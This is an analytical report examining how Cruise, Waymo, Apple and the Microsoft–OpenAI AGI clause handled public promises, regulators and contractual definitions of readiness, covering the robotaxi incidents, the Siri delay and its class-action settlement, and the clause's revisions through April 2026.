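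On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which could not avoid striking her. The car's software had tracked her correctly up to then, but it classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side collision instead of making an emergency stop, so the car moved forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that a mapping error had contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

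Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could not establish what Cruise's remote assistance team had seen that night. This gap is important because a remote team is part of the safety case for an empty car.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with the authorities afterwards. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to Cruise. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. At those meetings, Cruise played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but nobody mentioned it aloud, and poor internet connections probably spoiled the video in three of the meetings. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

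Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of what Cruise owed the public. Cruise had paid for the investigation, but it did not publish the report purely by choice. Cruise (2024) acknowledged that a judge had ordered the company to file it with the utilities regulator. In November 2024 Cruise gave a harsher account than the law firm's conclusion about the meetings, admitting to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash and agreeing to pay $500,000.

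The principal findings that Cruise published include nothing about revenue targets or expansion. Commentators who blame the targets are inferring their role from the timing. The inference is reasonable, because a company trying to grow fast has a strong motive to correct a damaging story about its cars, and Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on showing that the Nissan had caused the accident. But a company with no growth targets would also want to correct that story. The lawyers were investigating the crash and its aftermath, so their findings offer little evidence about why Cruise had so many cars on the road.

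Second-hand accounts of the report may be unreliable. Luu read five news stories about it, then skimmed the report, and concluded that the writers of four had probably not read it.

The possible fines were small compared with the revenue Cruise hoped for. Fortune (2024) reported that the allegations of a cover-up could cost it $1.5 million in one proceeding, and that it had offered $75,000. Losing the permits did far more damage. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise's cars did carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so the company never loosened the meaning of "driverless", but it failed to tell regulators plainly what one of the cars had done.

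### Waymo, which sells finished rides

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has offered driverless rides around Phoenix since late 2018. It does not sell cars with a promise of future autonomy, so it has no prepaid customers to satisfy by redefining what they bought. It gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

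Waymo did the analysis itself, but it covers so many miles that the result is much stronger evidence than anything available for Tesla's empty cars. An average over all driving can still hide a weakness in one kind of situation, such as freeway roadworks, where Waymo turned out to have problems.

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes a video of another trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The DMV called the incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Despite that headline, the order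 covered only California, but Waymo chose to extend the pause to its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been using freeways in five of its 13 areas. By the end of November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

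Waymo sells finished rides, but it still gains by opening more roads and cities. Freeways make airport trips and long journeys much faster, and by April the company had announced about 20 further cities. Its return to freeways with a fix that didn't work may reflect haste or an honest engineering mistake on a hard problem. Waymo cannot return to freeways again by redefining readiness, however, because the DMV, which gains nothing from the rides, will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that its correction is effective.

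### Why the comparison cannot show cause

Tesla's record partly supports the idea that dates affect what a company announces. It opened Dallas and Houston within days of its April results, and Tampa and Orlando the day before its July results. But it opened Fort Worth 12 days after its October results, when it had no quarterly call to prepare for. The record gives less support to the idea that the dates pushed unsafe cars onto the road. Tesla repeatedly missed its deadlines, kept monitors in its cars for months after Musk had said they would be gone, and expanded more slowly than investors wanted.

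Three companies are too few to rule out other explanations. The companies use different technology, started at different times and answer to different regulators. Tesla's driverless cars run mostly in Texas and Florida, which restrict them less than California does, so an incident that would end Waymo's access to freeways in San Francisco might have no such consequence for Tesla in Austin. Waymo's cars also drive far more miles, so they have many more chances to encounter a rare situation that their software handles badly.

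Ambitious dates and early launches may also have a common cause. Engineers who believe their system is nearly ready will encourage their chief executive to announce a date and will also want to put cars on the road. The announcement and the launch would then occur together even if the announcement put no pressure on anyone. Internal records would help to separate these explanations, particularly records of managers overruling a safety objection to meet a public date. It would also help to look at many launches across many companies and compare crash rates per mile for those just before a deadline with the rates for other launches.

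## Apple's personalised Siri, advertised in 2024 and delayed

Apple promised a new Siri in June 2024 and advertised it to sell phones. It never charged separately for the assistant, so this was a pre-announcement rather than an advance sale like Tesla's Full Self-Driving. When the features weren't ready, Apple announced a delay and withdrew its advertising. It later agreed to pay buyers $250 million, and it released a rebuilt Siri in 2026.

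### What Apple showed in June 2024

Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, a collection of AI features for iPhones, iPads and Macs, on 10 June 2024 (Apple, 2024). Some changes to Siri were small, such as letting users type to it, handling stumbled words better and making the edge of the screen glow while it was active. Apple also made larger promises that Siri would use personal context, recognise what was on the screen and take actions inside apps.

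With personal context, Siri would search the owner's messages, emails and other files. The owner could say "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended" without remembering whether Jamie had sent a text or an email. If the owner asked when Mom's flight was landing, Siri would find the flight details and check them against live tracking. Siri would also be aware of what was on the screen, so when a friend texted a new address, the owner could say "Add this address to his contact card". It would take hundreds of new actions in Apple's and other companies' apps, such as sending the photos from Saturday's barbecue to Malia.

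These were fairly good acceptance criteria, because an owner with a suitable message on the phone could test them in seconds. But Apple did not say how often Siri had to answer correctly, so it could have claimed to have kept its promise with a version that worked half the time.

Apple said that Apple Intelligence would arrive that autumn as a beta, or test version, and that "some features" would follow "over the course of the next year", but did not say which ones. Nellis (2026), in *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250 million*, reported that Apple had promised the Siri upgrades with that autumn's phones, but the written announcement allowed for a release well into 2025.

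Apple also mixed its tenses, writing in the main text that Siri "will be able to" take the new actions but in a picture caption that Siri "can now take hundreds of new actions". A reader who looked mainly at the pictures could have thought the features already worked.

### The advertisements and the delay

Apple promoted its personalised Siri in a commercial called "More Personal Siri", starring the actor Bella Ramsey, according to PhoneArena's *This is how much eligible U.S. iPhone users might receive*. Ramsey's character half recognises a man and asks Siri for the name of someone she met at a café a couple of months earlier, which Siri supplies. The iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024 without this feature.

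On 7 March 2025 Apple announced that the features might not arrive until 2026, according to *Apple iPhone 16 Personalized Siri Investigation*, a page where the law firm Lieff Cabraser sought clients. Apple then withdrew the advertisements after running them for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action*.

In Apple's favour, it announced the delay before the year it had allowed itself was over. But by then it had spent about six months, including the Christmas season, selling the phone by advertising a Siri that did not exist. Its new forecast was also vague, saying only that the features would arrive "in the coming year", according to The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m*. Apple later said they would arrive with iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's software.

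### What Apple delivered in 2026

On 8 June 2026 Apple (2026) announced Siri AI. Developers could test it that day, and Apple promised users a beta later in the year. MacRumors reported that by late October Apple had released iOS 27.2, which added more languages to Siri AI.

| Promised in June 2024 | Announced in June 2026 | How closely they match |
|---|---|---|
| Find things in the owner's messages and emails, such as a podcast Jamie recommended | Find a restaurant a friend recommended, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email | Very closely |
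| Check Mom's flight details against live tracking | Search personal information and answer from the web, with no example that combines them | Partly |
| Act on what is on the screen, such as adding an address to a contact card | Answer questions about a text on the screen, then add a recipe to the Notes app | Closely, with a different example |
| Take "hundreds" of actions in Apple's and other companies' apps | Take "even more" actions across apps, with no number | Closely for Apple's apps, less clearly for others |
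| Work on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max | Work on both, and on the iPhone 16 and later | Fully |

Siri AI, the 2026 version, has all three of the main abilities Apple promised. The least certain is the ability to work with other companies' apps. Siri AI can search for personal information in those apps only if their developers connect them to Spotlight, Apple's search system. The apps that Apple's product page names as examples for actions (Messages, Music and Reminders) are Apple's own. Siri AI also has features Apple had not promised in this form, including open-ended conversation and a separate app that stores past chats.

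Apple described Siri as "rebuilt from the ground up". The AI models are a new generation but, as in the 2024 plan, some run on the phone and larger ones run on Apple's servers. A component called the system orchestrator connects them to an index of the owner's content and a set of app actions, both of which stay on the device. Apple had promised buyers results rather than a particular design, so rebuilding Siri was not in itself a failure to deliver. The rebuild suggests that the system behind the 2024 demonstration was far from finished, although Apple may have started again because better models had become available.

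Unlike Tesla's cars with the HW3 computer, every phone Apple sold with the promise of a personalised Siri can run the resulting Siri AI. A few extras, such as more expressive voices, need a newer phone, but Apple had not advertised those in 2024. Location affects access more than the phone model does, because Apple said in June that Siri AI would not be available at first on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, or on any device in China.

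It is harder to say how well the features work. In August, PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected* described the beta as far more intelligent than the old Siri, but complained that it sometimes cut off spoken requests. That is one reviewer's impression of unfinished software. A proper check would try each of the requests from June 2024 many times on ordinary people's phones.

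### Twenty features delivered and two missing

Buyers began suing in March 2025. Their lawyers' *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (Clarkson, King, Danitz and colleagues, 2026) sets out both sides' arguments. Apple argued that its marketing was not misleading because it had already delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features and had said from the beginning that features would arrive over time. It also argued that people buy new iPhones for many reasons unrelated to Siri.

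In a statement to MacRumors, Apple said the dispute was about "the availability of two additional features". It listed features it had delivered, including live translation, writing tools and Genmoji, which makes custom emoji. Counting features gives Genmoji the same weight as an assistant that can search someone's messages and act on what it finds. By that count, Apple would seem to have kept 91% of its promise if it delivered 20 features out of 22, whichever two were missing. The word "additional" also makes the missing features sound like extras, although Apple had built a commercial around one of them.

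The buyers cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which prospective iPhone buyers were more interested in the upgraded Siri than in any other Apple Intelligence feature. The survey is good evidence against counting every feature equally, but weaker evidence about why people bought the phone, because someone who prefers Siri to Genmoji may still be buying mainly for the camera or to replace a broken phone.

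The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertising run by the Better Business Bureau, reviewed Apple's claim that Apple Intelligence was "available now". According to Clarkson and colleagues, the Division found that this conveyed that the updated Siri was available at launch, when it was not. Unlike the California DMV in Tesla's case, the Division cannot suspend a company's licence. It also cannot fine anyone.

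Its finding shows how a collective name can make a claim literally true but misleading. Apple could say that Apple Intelligence was available because some parts of it were. A customer who had seen the Ramsey commercial would reasonably have taken the name to include what Ramsey did in it. An AI company can make such a claim without changing any definition if it releases enough of the easier features first.

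### Landsheft v. Apple and the price premium

Peter Landsheft sued Apple in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 19 March 2025. *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) confirms the date and lists claims of false advertising, fraud and breach of contract on behalf of people who bought phones. The court combined the case with seven similar ones, and the joint complaint eventually had 69 named plaintiffs. The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026) correctly calls it a consumer class action, but several reports misdescribed it, including one by Nellis that called it a shareholder lawsuit filed in 2024.

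The buyers had received working phones, so they could claim only part of the price as a loss. They argued that they had paid a price premium, meaning that Apple's advertising had made the phones more expensive than they would have been if buyers had known the truth. Suppose a phone sells for $800 with the promise of the new Siri and would have sold for $740 without that promise. Everyone who paid $800 has then lost $60, including people who would have bought the phone anyway.

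A survey expert and an economist hired by the buyers' lawyers estimated the premium at $61.06 per phone (Lake, 2026, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*). The theory suits a class action because it gives every buyer the same loss. Its weakness is that Apple sets the price. If Apple would have charged $800 either way, buyers received a less valuable phone than they expected but did not pay extra. A survey can more easily measure how much people value a feature than show what Apple would have charged without it.

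Apple asked the court to dismiss the case in September 2025, arguing in part that the buyers had not shown that they relied on its statements. The two sides reached an outline agreement that December, before any ruling, so no judge decided whether the theory was right. They signed the settlement on 5 May 2026. For the settlement only, Apple accepted that the buyers could act as a class, so they avoided the dispute over class status that Tesla's customers later lost.

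### What buyers will receive

The settlement covers US residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, except those who bought it to resell. There are about 37 million such phones. Claimants must state that, when they bought the phone, they expected a Siri Apple Intelligence feature that they did not receive.

Apple pays $250 million regardless of how many people claim, and it doesn't get back any unclaimed money. The standard payment is $25 per phone, but it rises to as much as $95 if few people claim and falls if many do. In May the lawyers planned to request up to $70 million in fees and about $6.2 million for expenses, administration and awards to the named plaintiffs. If the court grants all of this, about $174 million will be left for buyers.

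| Valid claims | Share of eligible phones | Payment per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 5% | $95 (the maximum) |
| 2.85 million | 8% | $61 |
| 7 million | 19% | $25 |
| 37 million | 100% | $4.70 |

By the buyers' own estimate of the premium, their total loss was about $2.26 billion, of which Apple is paying around 11%. Lake reports that in November 2026 their lawyers nevertheless told the court that claimants would probably receive the full $61.06 they arguably overpaid, and perhaps more. This is possible because the lawyers expected few people to claim, so owners would receive nothing for more than nine in ten eligible phones. Buyers who neither claim nor opt out still give up their right to sue Apple over the same facts.

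Judge Noël Wise gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she rejected an objection from five of the plaintiffs, who thought the settlement should distinguish between buyers because some had much more valuable claims than others. She reasoned that the Siri features had the same underlying value on every eligible phone. She also thought payments were unlikely to approach the $95 limit because so many buyers would hear about the settlement, although the lawyers' later estimate suggests that relatively few had responded.

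The settlement still needs final approval. Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to claim, object or opt out. The court moved the final hearing from September 2027 to 24 February 2027. Payments are due 60 days after the settlement takes effect, and an appeal would delay them.

Apple has denied wrongdoing throughout and admits none in the settlement, which also makes a trial over these purchases unlikely. The buyers' lawyers reviewed more than 14,000 documents from Apple and received sworn answers about how and when it had developed the features. A trial might have shown the public what Apple's managers knew about Siri's progress when they approved the commercial.

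### The shareholders' lawsuits

Shareholders have sued separately, and the buyers' settlement does not affect their claims. South Korea's National Pension Service leads a class action by investors who say the delays cost them billions of dollars, according to *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn’t deliver* (Gioino, 2026). They say Apple's statements about Siri inflated its share price until the company acknowledged the delay. Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, and the court had not ruled on that request as of May 2026.

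Under American securities law, the investors generally have to show that Apple knew its statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true. The buyers did not have to show this, because an advertisement can mislead customers even if the company believed it. Apple's internal records would therefore be central to the investors' case if it went ahead. The investors also complain about Apple's dispute with the games company Epic, which would make it harder to work out how much of any loss came from Siri.

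In another case, shareholders are suing on behalf of Apple over the same delays. Any damages in a derivative action like this normally go to the company, not to the shareholders who bring it.

### Why Apple announced a delay

In March 2025, Apple said that the more personal Siri features were late. It could instead have released a weak version of them, or pointed to the redesigned Siri with its glowing border, and said that the more personal assistant had arrived. The features it announced in 2026 are still recognisable as the ones it had shown in 2024.

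The demonstration probably made relabelling difficult, because millions of owners could have asked Siri when Mom's flight was landing and posted the wrong answers online. But a demonstration doesn't prevent relabelling by itself, since Tesla's customers can also see that they still have to watch the road. Apple's time limit may have mattered more. Tesla made full self-driving depend on validation and regulatory approval, so it could keep waiting without announcing anything. Apple had said the remaining features would come within about a year, so it could not have stayed silent past late 2025 without breaking that promise.

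Apple's own quality standards may also have contributed to the delay. An assistant that acts inside apps can do real damage when it misunderstands a request, for instance by sending private photos to the wrong person, and a careful company would hold back a version that did this even occasionally. But the delay is equally consistent with features that worked too badly for any company to release.

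Landsheft sued 12 days after Apple announced the delay, so his case did not cause the announcement, but Apple's lawyers could easily have foreseen such a claim. Each further month of advertising would have added buyers with the same complaint. Apple limited their number by announcing the delay and withdrawing the commercial, and the settlement period ends three weeks after the announcement.

The small sum at stake also made the admission easier. The settlement costs Apple $6.76 for each eligible phone, less than 1% of the price of an $800 model. If Apple had sold the new Siri as a separate $100 option on all 37 million of those phones, full refunds would have cost $3.7 billion, and Apple would have been much more tempted to call a partial version complete. Apple also hopes to sell the same people another phone within a few years, so disappointing them twice could cost it far more than the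 settlement.

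## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

The AGI clause in Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership, which dates from 2019, would have changed Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI. The companies agreed to this with billions of dollars at stake, even though neither could measure AGI. Unlike Apple's customers, who had no say in how Apple worded its promises about Siri, Microsoft negotiated its terms. The companies revised the clause in 2023 and 2025 and dropped it in 2026. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI never used it.

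### The 2019 contract

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that limited how much investors could earn, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July. OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, but it held back AGI itself. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause excluding AGI was supposed to keep a world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company.

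The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) describes a 36-page agreement that defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The software developer Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI had used almost the same words in April 2018 in its Charter, a statement of its mission. The companies took a sentence that explained OpenAI's purpose and used it to settle who could use its technology.

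A vague definition does little harm in a mission statement, but the parties to a contract have to be able to tell whether it has been met. Fletcher and Khan asked which humans the system must outperform. The definition also leaves open whether "most economically valuable work" means most jobs or most wages. Suppose 60% of a country's workers have physical jobs but earn only 45% of its wages. A system that runs on computers and outperforms people at all the other work would cover 40% of jobs and 55% of wages, so it would be AGI only if work is measured by wages.

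OpenAI described AGI differently in its public announcement of the partnership, as a system that would master a field of study "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one human. A system that did brilliant research in mathematics, chemistry and law could meet that description and still be unable to do most paid work.

OpenAI's board had the right to decide when AGI had arrived. Accounts differ on what Microsoft would then have lost. According to Willison, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" suggests that Microsoft would have kept the older models and lost access only to AGI and whatever followed it. Even that would have hurt Microsoft, because its products depended on OpenAI's latest models.

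Press accounts of the 2019 contract describe no special procedure for Microsoft to contest a declaration of AGI. Under American contract law, a party with this kind of discretion must generally use it in good faith, so Microsoft could probably have challenged a declaration that no reasonable board would have made. But a judge would have had to decide what counts as "most economically valuable work", and Microsoft might have lost access to new models during the case.

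Microsoft accepted these terms because it did not expect them to matter. According to The Information, a technology business publication, Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. In an invented example, if Microsoft's rights were worth $20 billion and the chance of losing them was 1%, the clause's expected cost would be $200 million. If the chance later rose to 30%, the expected cost would rise to $6 billion.

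Musk's trial made the definition public, but no court has ruled on what it means. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case", as The Information reported. She also barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

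### The profit test added in 2023

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the companies reportedly added a second test, called "sufficient AGI". The Decoder, summarising a report by The Information, says Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. The AI did not have to earn the money first, but Microsoft had to approve the method the board used.

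Microsoft's share of those maximum profits was $92 billion. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a digest of the court filings, shows where the figure came from:

| Investment | Amount | Maximum return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | About 7 |

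The technology news site GeekWire reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the company's board the same total in a January 2023 memo, and that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed it in court. The better-known figure of about $100 billion covers all of OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft. It comes from an earlier report by The Information, which Willison quotes.

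The threshold was also due to rise. A footnote in Smith's memo showed Microsoft's return increasing by 20% a year from 2025. Four increases would take it to about $191 billion if they applied to the full $92 billion, or to $156 billion if they applied only to the $60 billion from 2023, as Ithildin describes. If the test used Microsoft's maximum return, it would have become stricter every year without any change to its wording. A system able to earn $100 billion would have passed in 2024 and failed after the first increase.

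The Information wrote in 2024 that AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI's systems could earn $100 billion in profit, which suggested that this test had replaced the original definition. In the later account, OpenAI and Microsoft added the profit test to the 2019 clause, which remained in force. Given the 2024 wording, it is understandable that many accounts merge the two tests and report that the companies defined AGI as $100 billion in profit.

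The difference affects how much protection Microsoft had. If the profit test had replaced the 2019 definition, OpenAI could not have declared AGI without using a method Microsoft had approved. If both applied, the board could still have declared AGI alone under the 2019 definition. The second reading better fits the events of 2025, when Microsoft was pressing OpenAI to remove the AGI clause. Microsoft would have had much less reason to do that if it could already block a declaration by rejecting the method.

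### How the same system could pass one test and fail the other

The 2019 test depends on how well a system does people's work, and the 2023 test depends on how much money its owner could make from it. That amount also depends on competition, prices and the number of customers, so a system could meet one test and not the other.

| Invented system | Outperforms people at most valuable work? | Able to earn $92 billion? |
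|---|---|---|
| Software that beats people at most jobs, while five rivals sell equivalents for little more than they cost to run | Yes | No |
| A chatbot that does few jobs well but shows advertisements to two billion people | No | Yes |
| A specialised program that discovers a series of very profitable drugs | No | Yes |
| A system that beats people at most jobs, which OpenAI uses only for its own research | Yes | Depends on whether the method counts sales OpenAI does not plan to make |

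The first row poses the biggest problem for the profit test. If several companies had AI that transformed the whole economy, each might make little money from it, because competition would pass most of the benefit to customers.

Estimating what a system could earn also takes judgment. Suppose a new system would bring in $60 billion a year and cost $45 billion to run and sell, leaving a profit of $15 billion. Over five years it would earn $75 billion and fail the test, but over seven years it would earn $105 billion and pass. If competitors forced prices down and halved the profit, it would need more than 12 years to pass. The system's capabilities are the same in all three cases, so Microsoft could have delayed a declaration for years without disputing them, by insisting on a short period and pessimistic assumptions about competition.

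Microsoft and OpenAI's test would have been much harder to dispute if it had required $92 billion in profit already earned, which can be verified like the measures in the venture capital contracts Hart cites. But such a test would have done little to keep AGI out of Microsoft's sole control, because OpenAI might have spent years selling the technology before earning that much.

### What each company gained from the timing

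OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to resist. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and under the terms the companies published in October 2025, those payments would continue until a panel of experts verified AGI. If OpenAI's revenue were $40 billion a year, it would pay Microsoft $8 billion a year, so verifying AGI two years earlier would save OpenAI $16 billion that Microsoft would otherwise receive. Earlier verification would also let OpenAI license its models to Microsoft's competitors sooner.

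Microsoft had little to fall back on if it lost access. Its contract barred it from developing its own AGI until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder cites. Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and that this was why he wanted to be sure of access to the results. (IP, or intellectual property, here includes both the models and the methods for building them.)

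The chief executives' opinions about AGI matched their companies' interests. During the negotiations, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that AGI was in sight. Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed such claims as hype and benchmark-hacking, and proposed 10% annual growth in the world economy as the real test, according to The Decoder. At that rate the economy would double in a little over seven years. A system could meet the contract's definition long before growth reached 10%, since businesses take time to adopt new technology. Both men may have been sincere, since people who found a company to build AGI tend to be optimistic about it, and a chief executive who sells software to large firms has seen how slowly they change.

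OpenAI also had reasons to wait. It relied on Microsoft for much of its computing power, and a premature declaration could have led to a lawsuit and damaged its credibility with others. It needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company that could sell shares to the public. In the months before October 2025, Microsoft withheld that approval while OpenAI refused to give up the clause. OpenAI could use the clause to bargain without having to prove it had built AGI.

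Microsoft and OpenAI discussed a compromise that would have replaced AGI with "artificial superintelligence", moving the threshold further into the future. This would have tightened the acceptance criteria in Microsoft's favour, but openly and with the consent of OpenAI, which stood to lose, whereas a seller that quietly rewrites its order page does so without asking its buyers.

### The unreleased "Five Levels" paper

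The contract may also have affected what OpenAI was willing to publish about AGI. Wired reported in June 2025 that an internal paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities," had caused a debate at the company the previous year. The paper described stages of progress instead of a single point at which AI becomes general. People familiar with the matter told Wired that publishing the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI, and one said colleagues had mentioned the Microsoft partnership as a reason not to publish it.

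OpenAI denied withholding these ideas to protect the partnership. It said the paper was an early attempt to classify stages and terminology, not a scientific research paper.

Such a paper could have been inconvenient for OpenAI. If the company published a five-step scale with its best models near the bottom and declared AGI a year later, Microsoft's lawyers could quote the scale in court. Without a published scale, the board had more freedom to interpret the 2019 definition.

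The evidence that this influenced OpenAI is suggestive but thin. It comes mainly from anonymous sources, and companies shelve papers for many reasons, including weak results, disagreement among the authors and a loss of interest. Even if someone objected to the paper because of the contract, that objection may not have been decisive. But the concern was realistic, and it could arise at any company whose researchers define a term used in its contracts.

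### October 2025: a panel to verify AGI

On 28 October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement. Microsoft approved OpenAI's restructuring and received about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) said that an independent expert panel would now verify any AGI declaration by the company, so OpenAI's board could no longer settle the question alone.

The agreement also made some of Microsoft's most important rights independent of AGI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It could also now develop AGI alone or with other companies. This removed Microsoft's largest risk, that OpenAI's board could cut it off from the technology behind its own products by announcing AGI.

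Several other terms still depended on the panel:

- Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and remained the only cloud company that could offer OpenAI's models to software developers, until AGI.
- OpenAI continued to share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although it could spread the payments over a longer period.
- Microsoft had access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

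The research methods had already caused friction. The Decoder reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI development, had complained that OpenAI was not sharing what the contract required, and that his teams struggled to understand how its models reasoned step by step. The 2030 date limited the stakes of a dispute over these methods. If the panel verified AGI in 2029, Microsoft would lose its rights to them at most two years early.

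The revenue share had no such date in the published terms. If the panel never verified AGI, OpenAI might have had to keep paying indefinitely. At $40 billion of annual revenue and a 20% share, each year the panel took to decide would have been worth $8 billion to Microsoft, so the choice of experts would have mattered greatly to both companies.

Microsoft and OpenAI did not announce who would choose the experts on the panel, how many there would be, what evidence they would see or how large a majority they would need, nor did the companies publish a clearer definition of AGI. A panel can judge more impartially than a board with money at stake, but its members may still disagree about whether "most economically valuable work" includes physical work such as plumbing.

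The panel was also a one-sided safeguard, because it could reject a declaration that came too early but, under the published terms, had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI could stay silent if a declaration didn't suit it. Although AGI would end its payments, the agreement gave OpenAI at least one reason to hesitate. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to build its own AGI, thresholds on computing power applied to the resulting models until AGI was declared. A declaration might therefore have given a competitor more freedom.

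The agreement may have left the profit test for "sufficient AGI" without a threshold. The test had depended on the maximum profits that investors could receive, and GeekWire reports that the restructuring removed all caps on Microsoft's returns. The companies may have kept the old figure for the test or abandoned the test, but their announcement mentioned neither.

Neither company is known to have appointed anyone to the panel. OpenAI is not known to have made a formal declaration under the agreement, so the panel probably had nothing to consider in the six months before the next revision.

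### February 2026: the same definition

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding, including an investment from Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement the same day to reassure people that their own agreement had not changed. OpenAI said that Microsoft still had its exclusive licence. The statement also said, as Willison records, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same.

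Amazon's investment in OpenAI did not change the definition of AGI in Microsoft's contract, and OpenAI could not use the deal as a reason to revise that definition.

The statement did not include the unchanged definition, however. The 2019 contract was not yet public, and it was unclear whether "the contractual definition" meant the capability test, the profit test or both. Microsoft and OpenAI presumably knew, but outside investors could not check that the definition was unchanged without a published copy to compare it with.

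### April 2026: payments without AGI

Two months later, on 27 April 2026, the companies removed AGI from the financial terms. OpenAI (2026) said that it would continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stayed the same, but the total now had a cap. Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032 but lost its exclusivity, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

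| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's access to models | Until 2030, or until AGI if sooner | Until 2032, even after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Exclusive licence | Until AGI | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue, reportedly | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Who decided that AGI had arrived | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft approving the method for the profit test | OpenAI, then the expert panel | Nobody needs to decide |

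The Information reported that the payments are limited to $38 billion, according to GeekWire. At 20% of revenue, OpenAI would reach that limit after $190 billion of revenue. The financial data company PitchBook expects this to happen around 2028 (*An Eye on OpenAI*, 2026). If so, the payments will reach the limit and end before the 2030 date. Better AI could make this happen sooner by increasing OpenAI's sales, but calling that AI "general" would not change the payments.

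Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, concluded that the expert panel was gone too and that OpenAI might never have to announce AGI. Willison also concluded that the clause was dead, but added "as far as I can tell". His caution was justified, because the companies published a summary, not the amended contract. The summary mentions neither the panel nor the confidential research methods, which Microsoft had been due to lose access to when the panel verified AGI. The payments clearly no longer depend on AGI, and the licence very likely doesn't either. It is less certain whether access to the research methods still does. PitchBook notes that the companies have not disclosed what happens after 2030.

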